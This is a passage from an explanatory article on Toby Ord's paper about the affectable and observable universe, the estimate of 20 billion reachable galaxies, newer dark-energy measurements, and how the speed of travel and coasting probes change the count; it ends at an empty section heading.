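# Toby Ord's "The Edges of Our Universe" and the figure of 20 billion affectable galaxies

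## What the paper asks and the four regions it distinguishes

*The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by Toby Ord, is a paper about how much of the universe people on Earth can observe and how much they can affect. In principle, we can observe signals from matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light years away, but a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region we can affect has only about 4.5% of the volume of the region we can observe. More than 95% of the galaxies we can observe are therefore permanently beyond our influence, however fast our descendants travel.

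Ord is a philosopher who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute (2021) listed the paper under "macrostrategy", its heading for work on humanity's long-term prospects. An appendix to Ord's earlier book on threats to humanity's future, *The Precipice* (2020), had proposed the region we can affect as the natural upper limit on a civilisation's size.

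Ord works out what the standard model of cosmology implies about causes and effects over very large distances. In this model, called ΛCDM, a constant "dark energy" makes the universe expand ever faster. He says the calculations need only square roots, integrals and a spreadsheet. The paper contains no new physics, and its contribution is mostly a vocabulary, together with an argument about which limits deserve attention. The regions he describes are spheres centred on Earth. None of them is the edge of the universe itself, and cosmologists expect the pattern of galaxies to continue much the same outside them.

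### Distance in an expanding space

Distant galaxies recede from us and from one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists explain this as an expansion of the space between the galaxies, and Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. The scale factor, written a(t), gives the size of space at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now, was close to 0 at the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago, and will reach 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled.

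Proper distance is the distance between two objects at a given moment, and it grows as space expands. Comoving distance is the proper distance divided by the scale factor, a(t), and it hardly changes for galaxies moving apart with the expansion. A galaxy at a proper distance of 10 billion light years today was 5 billion light years away when a(t) was 0.5 and will be 20 billion light years away when a(t) reaches 2, but its comoving distance is 10 billion light years at all three times. All the radii below are comoving. Because the scale factor is 1 today, they are also today's proper distances.

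Objects held together by a force keep their separation as space expands, like two weights joined by a strong spring on a stretching rubber sheet. This is true of atoms, planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, in which Ord counts 55 galaxies, and gravity will keep these within our reach permanently. Even the largest clusters held together by gravity have radii of only about 10 million light years, which is tiny compared with the billions of light years at issue here. The calculation can therefore treat everything outside the Local Group as moving with the expansion.

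Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can influence only the places and times that light from it could reach. These make up its future light cone. Its past light cone contains the places and times from which light could have reached it, and so everything that could have influenced the event or that an observer there could know about. The future light cones of any two events eventually overlap in a space that does not expand, but they may never overlap in one whose expansion keeps accelerating.

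### One limit and four regions

Light crosses one light year of the space around it every year, but the distance it covers on the comoving grid depends on the scale factor a(t). In a short time dt it advances by c·dt/a(t), where c is the speed of light, so it covers less of the grid each year as a(t) grows. In Ord's figures, a ray that set out at the Big Bang had covered 19.3 billion comoving light years after only 1 billion years, and has now covered 46.4 billion. It will have covered about 62.9 billion when the universe is 150 billion years old, and will gain only about 6 million more light years in the infinite time after that.

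Light can never cover more than 62.9 billion light years of comoving distance, even if it started at the Big Bang and travels for ever, because dark energy makes the expansion of the universe nearly exponential in the long run. Every light ray follows some part of the path that such light would take, and the four regions come from dividing or extending that path.

Light that set out at the Big Bang and reaches Earth today started from a place that is now 46.4 billion light years away. This distance is the radius of the observable universe. It is far larger than 13.8 billion light years because the matter at the starting point was much closer when the light left and has receded ever since. In practice we can't see quite that far, because the universe was opaque for roughly its first 380,000 years. The oldest light we can detect comes from about 45 billion light years away, although neutrinos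 or gravitational waves might let us observe the full distance.

After passing Earth, the ray can travel another 62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years. A signal we send now can get no further than that, so the sphere of this radius is the affectable universe. Even very weak influences count as affecting something. Stray photons from a television broadcast will approach the boundary, though they may be too faint and too stretched for anyone there to detect. A traveller who goes beyond about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius, can never come home or send back a report.

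The present moment only divides a path of fixed length, so the two radii must add up to the same total at every date:

observable radius + affectable radius = 62.9 billion light years

As time passes, the dividing point moves along the path, so the observable radius grows and the affectable radius shrinks by the same amount, currently about one light year per year. The two were equal, at roughly 31.5 billion light years each, when the universe was about 4.1 billion years old. Before then, an observer could have set out for galaxies whose light had not yet arrived. Since then, some of the places we can see have been too far away to reach.

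As time goes to infinity, the affectable radius shrinks to zero and the observable radius grows to 62.9 billion light years. Ord calls this largest sphere the eventually observable universe. It holds more than twice as many galaxies as we can observe today, but we will only ever see the early part of each one's history. If a galaxy is 31.5 billion light years away, light that left it more than 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang will never reach us. An observer on Earth would see events there slow down, dim and redden as they approached that date. After about 2 trillion years, expansion would stretch even gamma rays from outside our own group of galaxies to wavelengths longer than the entire eventually observable universe, so that group may be all that anyone could detect.

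All this assumes that the observer stays in our galaxy. Someone who moved to the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, would eventually see 50 million light years further in that direction and 50 million less in the opposite one. A traveller close to the edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, could see another 62.9 billion light years outwards. The ultimately observable universe therefore has a radius of 62.9 + 16.5 = 79.4 billion light years. No single observer could see all of it, but our descendants could in theory see any part they chose. Ord suggests that philosophers of science should use this boundary, rather than a smaller one, when they ask whether something is observable in principle.

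### Old terms and new ones

Only "observable universe" was a standard term before the paper. Cosmologists did have names for the boundaries of two of the other regions.

| Region | Radius (billion light years) | What it contains | Established name of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Everything a signal sent from Earth now could ever reach | Event horizon |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Everything whose light could have reached Earth by now | Particle horizon |
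| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Everything whose light will ever reach Earth | Future visibility limit |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Everything that travellers from Earth could ever see parts of | None |

Ord's case for renaming concerns the event horizon. Cosmologists usually define it by what we will be able to see, so that an event happening now will one day be visible from Earth only if it is inside the horizon. Light takes equally long in either direction, so the same sphere marks how far a signal from Earth can get. Ord accepts that the two definitions always agree, but he objects that the usual one suits an astronomer waiting at a telescope. People have little obvious reason to care whether something billions of light years away is happening now or happened a million years ago, but they might care which places they can still affect. Ord thinks the usual definition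 has kept cosmologists from noticing how much the boundary matters for the future of intelligent life. He also writes that, to his knowledge, the region inside it had no official name.

Earlier work did put more emphasis on what we can see than on what we can affect, but the limit on what we can affect was already in print. *A Map of the Universe* (2005), by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, marks an "outward limit of reachability" and notes that we can see many galaxies that we will never be able to visit or signal. They calculated this limit by subtracting the distance light has already covered from the total it can ever cover. In units of the Hubble radius (the speed of light divided by the present expansion rate), that is 4.50 minus 3.38, or 1.12, which came to about 15.5 billion light years with the measurements of the time. Their map also shows the "future visibility limit", at about 62 billion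 light years. For these regions, Ord's contribution was to name the space inside boundaries that others had computed. The ultimately observable universe is more likely to be a new idea, since Ord had found no earlier discussion of it.

Ord's new vocabulary has had some use outside cosmology's reference works. The mathematical physicist John Baez presented Ord's chart of the four regions on his blog in *Four ‘Universes’* (2023). Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, a chapter for an encyclopedia of astrophysics, describes the same limits in the older terms of particle and event horizons. The affectable universe, as Ord calls it, is also known as the "reachable universe".

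### Galaxies that recede faster than light

The limit of our influence lies outside the Hubble volume, the sphere around us within which galaxies recede more slowly than light. A galaxy's recession speed is its proper distance multiplied by the Hubble parameter H, the rate at which space expands in proportion to its size. The radius of the Hubble volume is therefore c/H, which is now 14.4 billion light years. People often mistake this radius for the limit of our influence because they assume that light could never pass between us and a galaxy receding faster than light.

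Galaxies receding faster than light can still be observable, though experts as well as lay readers have made the mistake of thinking otherwise. *Expanding Confusion*, a 2003 paper by Davis and Lineweaver, lists 25 wrong or easily misread statements about superluminal (faster-than-light) recession and related matters from textbooks, popular books and research papers. One is Richard Feynman's remark, in his lectures on gravitation, that such galaxies "would never be observable by hypothesis".

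These speeds are consistent with relativity, because none of the galaxies overtakes a beam of light, which relativity rules out. Each galaxy is almost at rest in its own surroundings, and its distance from us grows because the space in between expands.

A photon emitted towards Earth from just outside the Hubble volume can still cross into it. The photon moves towards us at the speed of light, but the space around it recedes slightly faster, so at first the photon gets further away. Meanwhile the Hubble volume grows, because its radius is c/H and H is falling. H can fall even while the expansion of the universe accelerates, because H is the growth rate of the scale factor divided by the scale factor itself. As Davis explains, the scale factor increases more quickly than its growth rate does unless the expansion is at least exponential. The edge of the Hubble volume therefore overtakes the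 photon, which is then in a region that recedes more slowly than light and begins to get closer to us. The galaxy that emitted it has by then moved further away and still recedes faster than light.

Astronomers routinely observe light that the expansion of space at first carried away from us. Davis and Lineweaver calculated that this is true of any light now arriving from roughly the first 5 billion years of cosmic history. They also found that every galaxy with a redshift above about 1.46 is now receding faster than light. (Redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here.) Astronomers already knew of hundreds of such galaxies in 2003.

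The same reasoning applies to signals we send. A galaxy 15.5 billion light years away recedes at about 1.08 times the speed of light (15.5 divided by 14.4). A signal sent towards it today also gains speed relative to Earth, because the space it crosses is receding too, and it eventually reaches the galaxy. On the comoving grid, the galaxy stays at 15.5 billion light years, and the signal can cover 16.5 billion.

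The mistaken rule would hold if the expansion were exactly exponential. H would then stay constant, the Hubble volume would stop growing, and its edge would coincide with the event horizon. Davis and Lineweaver suspect that the error comes partly from the steady-state theory, a once popular rival to the Big Bang that predicted such an expansion. Our universe is approaching exponential expansion but has not reached it. The edge of the Hubble volume is 14.4 billion light years away and the event horizon is 16.5 billion light years away, and about a third of the volume of the affectable universe lies between them.

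## How dark energy sets the edge of what we can affect

The radius of the affectable universe is the sum of the steps of c·dt/a(t) that light takes across the comoving grid, from today, t₀, into the infinite future:

radius = c × ∫ dt/a(t), from t₀ to ∞

Infinitely many steps can still add up to a finite distance if the scale factor a(t) grows fast enough. If it grows exponentially at a constant rate H, the total is c/H. In a universe that contained only matter, gravity would keep slowing the expansion, and a(t) would grow as t to the power 2/3. The total distance would then increase without limit, as the cube root of time, so a signal from Earth would eventually reach any galaxy. Dark energy, rather than expansion alone, therefore puts galaxies beyond our influence.

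### Calculating the radius

To get a number, we need to know how the expansion rate will change. Matter thins out as space expands, so its density is proportional to 1/a³, while a constant dark energy keeps the same density. General relativity relates these densities to the Hubble parameter:

H = H₀ × √(Ωm/a³ + ΩΛ)

Here H₀ is the Hubble parameter today, and Ωm and ΩΛ are the shares of matter and dark energy in today's total energy density. (Radiation makes up only about 0.01% of the total and hardly affects the result.) H is also the growth rate of a(t) divided by a(t), so dt equals da/(aH). Putting this into the first formula, and writing u for 1/a, gives an integral over a finite range, from u = 0 in the infinite future to u = 1 today:

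radius = (c/H₀) × ∫ du/√(ΩΛ + Ωm·u³), from 0 to 1

Ord takes c/H₀ as 14.4 billion light years, ΩΛ as 0.692 and Ωm as 0.308. With these values, the expression inside the integral equals 1.202, 1.198, 1.170, 1.103 and 1 at u = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Simpson's rule estimates the integral by multiplying these five numbers by 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1, adding the results and dividing by 12. This gives about 1.146, which multiplied by 14.4 billion light years is 16.5 billion light years. Ord got the same answer using a spreadsheet with about 6,000 rows. The limit corresponds to a redshift of 1.8, and every galaxy with a higher redshift is already out of reach.

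Popular accounts sometimes put the limit at about 18 billion light years. With Ord's proportions of matter and dark energy, a limit that large would require an expansion rate about 8% lower than the one he uses. The 18 billion figure may come from confusing the boundary's present size with its eventual size, which is 17.3 billion light years in proper distance.

### The eras of connection and isolation

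The boundary barely moves in proper distance. As matter thins out, H approaches H₀√ΩΛ and the radius approaches 14.4/√0.692, or 17.3 billion light years. But galaxies keep receding past the boundary, because the distances between them will eventually double every 12 billion years. When the universe is 150 billion years old, the scale factor will be about 2,750 and the boundary's comoving radius only about 6 million light years. Ord calculates that nobody in the Local Group will then be able to reach any other group. Earlier estimates he cites put this date at 100 and 175 billion years.

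Other groups and clusters will become isolated at about the same time, so Ord divides cosmic history at that point into an "era of connection" and an "era of isolation". At typical times in the era of connection, billions of galaxies are within reach. A civilisation that wanted to spread would have to reach them before they became inaccessible, and set each settlement on a good course while it still could. Neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before losing contact, but wars and disasters could also spread between them.

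In the era of isolation, no disaster could spread from one galaxy group to another, and each settlement would have trillions of years before its stars went dark. The Milky Way and Andromeda would have merged, and the dwarf galaxies around them would have joined them within about 450 billion years. Ord expects most of the computation and most of the lives that a civilisation could ever support to fall in this era. One reason is that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills space cools as space expands. After 500 billion years, the radiation would be at about a trillionth of its current temperature. Ord treats the resulting gain in computation as an upper bound, since hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures.

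The distance of 17.3 billion light years would also limit the size of anything built in this era, because nothing that drifted further away could return. Ord points out that this seems to rule out the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 scheme for sustaining an infinite amount of thought on a finite supply of energy, because the scheme needs structures that grow for ever.

### If w is constant but not −1

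So far we have taken w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, to be exactly −1. For any other constant value, the density of dark energy is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)). Once dark energy dominates, the distance that light covers while the scale factor grows by da is proportional to a^((3w−1)/2)·da. These distances add up to a finite total only if the exponent is below −1, which requires w to be below −1/3. This is also the condition for the expansion to accelerate in the long run.

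If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion accelerates without becoming exponential. Ord describes the results as "roughly similar", since only a finite number of galaxies are ever affectable, but that number can differ considerably. If w were −0.9 and Ord's other constants stayed the same, the affectable region would have a radius of about 19.4 billion light years and a volume over 60% larger than at w = −1. The radius grows without limit as w approaches −1/3.

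If w is above −1/3, light can travel past arbitrarily many galaxies. Ord doubts that this would give a civilisation unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives, and in a large enough universe a civilisation would eventually meet others expanding towards it. Each civilisation might still control a region of empty space that grew for ever, so Dyson's scheme might become possible again.

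If w is below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. The scale factor becomes infinite in a finite time, and the expansion tears apart clusters, then galaxies and planets, and finally atoms. Cosmologists call this the "Big Rip". A civilisation could affect only a finite region, and would also have much less time to do so.

### Evidence that dark energy is changing

When Ord wrote his paper, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. More recent surveys have found signs that w is changing. Cosmologists usually test for this with a simple formula:

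w = w0 + wa × (1 − a)

In the very early universe, when a was close to 0, w was w0 + wa, and today it is w0. A constant dark energy would have w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

The tests combine three kinds of data. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars of nearly standard brightness, so their apparent brightness indicates their distance. Baryon acoustic oscillations were sound waves in the early universe. They left a typical spacing of about 490 million light years between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can detect, extends these measurements back to the early universe.

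In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) released ruler measurements based on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, cite a preference for changing dark energy of 3.1σ when DESI is combined with the microwave background alone. (If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually ask for 5σ before they claim a discovery.) Adding supernovae gave different answers depending on the collection, but reanalyses have since brought the answers closer together, as Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, report:

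| Supernovae combined with DESI and the microwave background | First result | After reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The reanalysis of the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae corrected an approximate formula for the effect of dust and a weight of one third that had been rounded to 0.3. These corrections shifted what the supernovae alone implied about changing dark energy by less than 0.2σ but lowered the combined result by 1σ. Small errors in one data set can therefore have a large effect when data sets are combined. *Banana Split* (2026), another reanalysis, this time of the Union supernovae, found only 2.6σ evidence for changing dark energy.

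*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) used the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey. It covered supernovae, the ruler, how galaxies cluster, and how matter bends the light of galaxies behind it. With DESI and the microwave background included, the best fit was w0 = −0.82 and wa = −0.63, which is 3.0σ from a constant. Leaving out one kind of data at a time gave differences of 2.3σ to 3.2σ, with 2.6σ when all supernovae were left out. The best fit always had w0 above −1 and wa below 0, so a fault in the supernova data can't be the whole explanation.

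In September 2026, Camilleri and colleagues combined Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae into Unite, a sample of 2,884 likely Type Ia supernovae. Together with the other data, it gives w0 = −0.861 and wa = −0.60. These results favour changing dark energy at 3.1σ or 3.3σ, depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, favours changing dark energy only weakly. About half of the uncertainty comes from possible systematic errors, so Camilleri and colleagues warn that it is easy to read too much into the σ values. The evidence now casts some doubt on Ord's assumption that dark energy is constant, but it is well short of a discovery.

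### Is the expansion still accelerating?

Son and colleagues (2025) raised a more radical challenge in *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II*. They argue that, contrary to the standard assumption, a supernova's brightness still depends on the age of the star that exploded after astronomers have made their usual corrections. Distant supernovae come from younger stars, and if those supernovae are fainter after correction, astronomers will overestimate their distances and see too much acceleration. Son and colleagues also point out that data from DESI and the microwave background, without supernovae, do not show an accelerating universe today.

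Wiseman and colleagues (2026), in *Still Accelerating*, replied that the effect of age is either negligible or already part of the standard corrections. The group that proposed the age effect defended it in *Still non-accelerating* (2026). The Unite analysis included a test with a different model of supernova ages, and the result hardly changed. But that model came from Wiseman's earlier work, so the test doesn't settle the argument.

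Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, object to combining the data sets because they find that the sets conflict. They also find that no single set shows acceleration at a significant level when w is free to change, partly because each constrains w so weakly. The microwave background alone, for example, gives w0 = 2.4 ± 1.9. DESI and the microwave background together give w0 = −0.41, with an uncertainty of more than 0.2. Acceleration would need a value below about −0.52, so this result is compatible with either possibility. Camilleri and colleagues, using a different measure of conflict and newer supernova data, found no strong disagreement between the data sets as long as w can change. The case against present acceleration therefore looks much weaker than the case for changing dark energy. Our reach depends on future expansion, so even knowing whether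 expansion is accelerating today would not determine it.

### What changing dark energy would do to the limit

If w follows the formula above, the density of dark energy varies as

a^(−3(1+w0+wa)) × exp(−3wa(1−a))

With the Unite values, the density of dark energy falls to about 43% of today's when distances double (a = 2) and to about 12.5% when they triple. The expansion stops accelerating in roughly 10 billion years. Before distances have grown sixfold, matter is again denser than dark energy, and from then on the universe behaves more and more like one that contains only matter. The integral for the radius becomes infinite, so there is no event horizon and no era of isolation, and a signal could reach any galaxy given enough time.

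This prediction deserves little trust, because the formula is only a straight line fitted to data from the past, when a was 1 or less. Between the Big Bang and today, a goes from 0 to 1, so w stays between w0 + wa and w0. In the future a has no upper limit, so under the formula w also rises without limit. With the Unite values, w passes 0 when a is about 2.4 and 1 when a is about 4.1.

Other formulas fit the same data almost as well. Gialamas and colleagues tried one in which w stayed at exactly −1 until recently and then rose steeply. It fitted slightly worse than the straight line, but its best value for w today was −0.06, compared with −0.77. Because the two formulas give such different values for the present, neither is a reliable guide to the next 100 billion years.

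The papers that report these fits give values of w but not an event horizon. When the horizon is calculated with Ord's integral, the result depends heavily on how w changes in the future. If w stopped changing now and stayed at the Unite value of −0.861, the radius would be about 20.9 billion light years, and the affectable universe would have about twice the volume that Ord calculated. If w continued along the straight line, there would be no limit to the region we could affect.

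The universe could also collapse. Gialamas and colleagues examined a model in which dark energy is the energy of a field that changes over time, with the same kind of energy curve as the Higgs field of particle physics. If the lowest point of that curve is below zero, the field's negative energy eventually cancels the energy of everything else, and the expansion stops and reverses. They put the probability of collapse at 93.8%. The figure holds only if their model is right, and it depends on their starting assumptions about the model's parameters, which the data constrain only loosely. They also used the Dark Energy Survey's supernova data from before the recalibration that weakened the evidence, and in their best fit the universe does not collapse.

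If the universe collapsed, the integral would end at the "big crunch" instead of running for ever. Light would cover more of the comoving grid each year as space shrank, but in this model the total would still be finite. Our reach would depend on how much time was left, and could be more or less than 16.5 billion light years. Galaxies that are now receding from us would start to approach, and the crunch would end all civilisations at the same time, including any that had spread among those galaxies.

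## From a radius to 20 billion galaxies, and how travel speed changes the count

To turn the radius of the affectable universe into a number of galaxies, Ord multiplies its volume by the density of galaxies today. The radius is 16,500 million light years. He takes the density to be 0.0009 galaxies for every cube of space measuring a million light years along each side, or about one galaxy per 1,100 cubes:

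galaxies = 4/3 × π × 16,500³ × 0.0009 ≈ 17 billion

Ord reports 17.5 billion affectable galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion "to reflect the uncertainty". The same density of galaxies gives about 400 billion in the observable universe.

The density comes from Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications*. They combined surveys of galaxies at many distances, and therefore at many dates in cosmic history, and fitted a line to the number of galaxies per cubic megaparsec. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.)

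log₁₀(density) = −1.08 × log₁₀(age of the universe in billions of years) − 0.26

This gives 0.032 galaxies per cubic megaparsec when the universe is 13.8 billion years old, or 0.00093 per cube of a million light years, which reproduces the 17.5 billion. The two fitted numbers have errors of ±0.20 and ±0.06. If those errors are independent, they alone give a range of about 10 to 30 billion affectable galaxies. The surveys also start at a redshift of 0.2, roughly 2.4 billion years ago, so the value for today is extrapolated slightly beyond the data.

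### Why others count 2 trillion

Conselice and colleagues are better known for their estimate of 2 trillion galaxies in the observable universe. This is five times Ord's figure for the same region, although he took his density from their work.

The two counts refer to different dates. Conselice and colleagues counted galaxies as they were when the light now reaching us left them. About two thirds of their galaxies have redshifts above 5, so we see them as they were in roughly the first 1.2 billion years of the universe. Galaxies were far more numerous then, with about 0.7 per cubic megaparsec at a redshift of 8, more than 20 times today's density. Many of the small ones have since merged with other galaxies or broken up inside larger ones. Ord counts the galaxies that exist now, which makes more sense for estimating what a traveller could reach. Taking 4.5% of 2 trillion would give 90 billion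 affectable galaxies, most of which no longer exist as separate objects.

The count also depends on how small a galaxy can be. Conselice and colleagues included only galaxies whose stars total at least a million times the mass of the Sun, because most smaller objects nearby are star clusters or debris. Few surveys can detect galaxies that small at great distances, so they extrapolated the observed pattern to lower masses. With a minimum of 100,000 solar masses, their count was about seven times as large.

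Today's count would change much less. Among small galaxies, the number above a minimum mass M is roughly proportional to M^(α+1), where α describes how steeply small galaxies outnumber large ones. If reducing the minimum tenfold increases the count sevenfold, α is about −1.85, which is typical of the early universe. In surveys of the period closest to the present, α is between about −1.1 and −1.4, so the same reduction would multiply today's count by only 1.3 to 2.5.

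The local density itself is less certain. Conselice and colleagues also calculated that there would be about 280 billion galaxies out to a redshift of 8 if the density everywhere matched that in GAMA, a survey of nearby galaxies. This implies roughly 0.09 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, nearly three times the density from their fitted line, and would put about 50 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026), which models how self-copying probes might spread between galaxies, uses a round figure of 0.01 per cubic megaparsec, which would give only about 5 billion. The figure of 20 billion is therefore reasonable, but a different definition or survey could easily change it by a factor of three in either direction.

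### What the brightness of the sky can tell us

The New Horizons spacecraft, which flew past Pluto in 2015, offered a possible check on the galaxy count. It is so far from the Sun that sunlight reflected by dust no longer swamps the faint background glow from distant galaxies. *New Horizons Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background* (2020) reported a glow about twice as bright as known galaxies could explain. For undetected galaxies to explain the excess, surveys must have missed half of the galaxies above a certain brightness, or the number of faint galaxies must rise sharply just beyond what the surveys could detect.

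Many people mistakenly took the result as evidence against the figure of 2 trillion. NASA made the same mistake in the original version of its press release about the measurement, *New Horizons Spacecraft Answers Question*, and later corrected it. The brightness of the sky limits the total light from galaxies but not their number, because the faintest galaxies make up most of the count and add very little light. In the calculations by Conselice and colleagues, the total light barely increases beyond magnitude 30 (larger magnitudes are fainter), while the number of galaxies keeps rising until about magnitude 35.

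The excess has since largely disappeared. Postman, Lauer and colleagues (2024), in *New Synoptic Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background with New Horizons*, measured 16 patches of sky chosen for their darkness. They found a brightness of 11.2 units, of which known galaxies account for about 8.2. The remaining 3.0 ± 2.0 is not significantly different from zero. According to the Space Telescope Science Institute's press release *New Horizons Measurements Shed New Light on the Darkness of the Universe* (2024), an earlier test observation gave too low an estimate of the Milky Way light that dust scatters into the camera. These results make a large hidden population of bright stars less likely, but they neither confirm nor refute the figure of 20 billion galaxies.

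### Counting stars instead

Stars may be a better measure than galaxies of what is within reach. Counting a dwarf galaxy adds one to the number of galaxies but barely changes the number of stars. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), a study of possible alien radio signals, notes that galaxies with about 10 million Suns' worth of stars contain only a small fraction of all stellar mass. Mergers also affect a star count less, since two galaxies that merge become one but keep most of their stars.

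Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe between 10²¹ and 10²³, with an average mass of half the Sun's. More recent figures suggest a total near the bottom of this range. Kipping divides the measured mass of stars in a typical region of space by the same average mass, and gets about a billion stars per cubic megaparsec. The affectable universe has a volume of about 540 billion cubic megaparsecs, so it would contain about 5 × 10²⁰ stars. The 2025 radio study uses an average mass of 0.2 Suns, which would raise the total to about 1.4 × 10²¹. The density of stars would have to be nearly 200 times Kipping's for the total to reach 10²³.

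The 20 billion galaxies in Ord's count contain 5 × 10²⁰ stars, an average of about 30 billion each. The Milky Way has perhaps 250 billion, so the affectable universe has only about as many stars as 2 billion Milky Ways.

### The cube rule

All these totals are for travel at the speed of light. A craft that moves at a fraction F of light speed, relative to the galaxies it is passing, covers F·c·dt/a(t) of the comoving grid in a short time dt. If F stays constant, the craft always covers F times as much of the grid as light would, so its range is F times 16.5 billion light years. Volume depends on the cube of the radius:

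reachable galaxies = F³ × 20 billion

At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach 20 million galaxies, a thousandth of the total. At 50% it could reach 2.5 billion, and at 80% about 10 billion.

Kipping uses the same rule in reverse to work out how rare self-copying probes must be if they have not already filled the universe. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and one galaxy in a million had ever launched probes at 10% of light speed, those probes would have filled half the universe by now. At close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

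Keeping F constant is difficult. As space expands, a coasting craft's momentum falls in proportion to 1/a(t), so it gradually slows down relative to the galaxies around it. Light also loses momentum, but this stretches its wavelength and leaves its speed unchanged. To maintain its speed, a craft would need continuous thrust or regular stops to refuel and accelerate again.

Ord expects stopovers to work well because galaxies are typically only millions of light years apart. At half the speed of light, for example, a craft would take 10 million years to cross 5 million light years. Space currently expands by less than 0.1% in that time, so the craft would hardly slow down. It would also spend far longer coasting than accelerating, braking or preparing for the next trip, so its average speed could be close to its top speed.

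The cube rule assumes that matter is spread evenly, which is roughly true only over distances above about 300 million light years. A craft needs about 2% of light speed to get that far. For slower craft, the count depends on which groups and clusters are nearby. At about 0.2% of light speed, a craft starting from Earth's position could barely escape the Milky Way. A civilisation might overcome this limit by moving outwards in stages or using stars that drift between galaxies.

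### Probes that coast

Eight years before Ord's paper, his colleagues Armstrong and Sandberg published much lower counts for the same speeds in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They imagined launching probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe would coast after launch and use its engines only to stop.

| Speed | Range at constant speed (billion light years) | Galaxies at constant speed (Ord's rule) | Range when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies when coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) |
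|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 8.25 | 2.5 billion | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% of c | 13.2 | 10.2 billion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% of c | 16.3 | 19.4 billion | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

At 50% of light speed, the two counts differ by a factor of about 21, mostly because of coasting. With Ord's constants, a probe launched at that speed would coast about 4.3 billion light years, just over half the 8.25 billion it could cover at constant speed, and this reduces the volume about sevenfold. Armstrong and Sandberg also used older values for the expansion rate and dark energy, which reduce the volume by another factor of 1.2. They counted only "bright" galaxies, at a density about 2.2 times lower than the one behind Ord's 17.5 billion. The rest of the difference comes from Ord rounding up to 20 billion.

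At 99% of light speed, the gap is less than fivefold. Expansion reduces a probe's momentum rather than its speed directly, and a probe that starts very close to light speed can lose much of its momentum before it slows noticeably. Coasting therefore shortens the range of slow probes the most, by up to about half.

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could fairly easily spread between galaxies too. If so, the absence of visible aliens is harder to explain, because they could have come from other galaxies as well as our own. They ran their calculation backwards and found that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched 5 billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million.

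Their plan starts with robots taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector supplies power for more mining, so the work speeds up exponentially and takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then use the power to fire the probes, so the probes don't need to carry fuel to accelerate. The most demanding version needs all the swarm's power for six hours.

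Each probe carries a "replicator", a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980. Launching probes with this heavier replicator would use between about 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still a short time by cosmic standards.

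Slowing down is the hardest part, because the probe has to carry the fuel to do it. A nuclear fission rocket could stop a probe travelling at 50% of light speed, but it would have to weigh about 35 tonnes at launch to deliver 30 grams. The proposed designs for higher speeds are a 15-tonne fusion rocket for 80% and a 5-kilogram probe that uses antimatter for 99%. A probe sent to the most distant galaxies could instead carry almost no fuel and rely on the expansion of space for most of its braking.

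Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. The mass of fuel needed grows exponentially as efficiency falls. They assume that a fission rocket releases 90% of the energy theoretically available, while existing reactor designs could release just over 50%. According to their rocket equation, halving the efficiency would raise the launch mass about 300-fold, to nearly 10,000 tonnes. But they also leave out some things that would help, such as braking against a galaxy's magnetic field.

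Dust is just as serious a problem. At 99% of light speed, hitting a particle of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to reach a distant galaxy safely, and they allow for 40. But this number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as many large particles, each of the furthest galaxies would need about 31¹⁰ unshielded probes, or hundreds of trillions. They accept that travel beyond the Local Group would then be "problematic". Shielding might solve this, but their calculation does not include any.

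### Affecting, settling and returning

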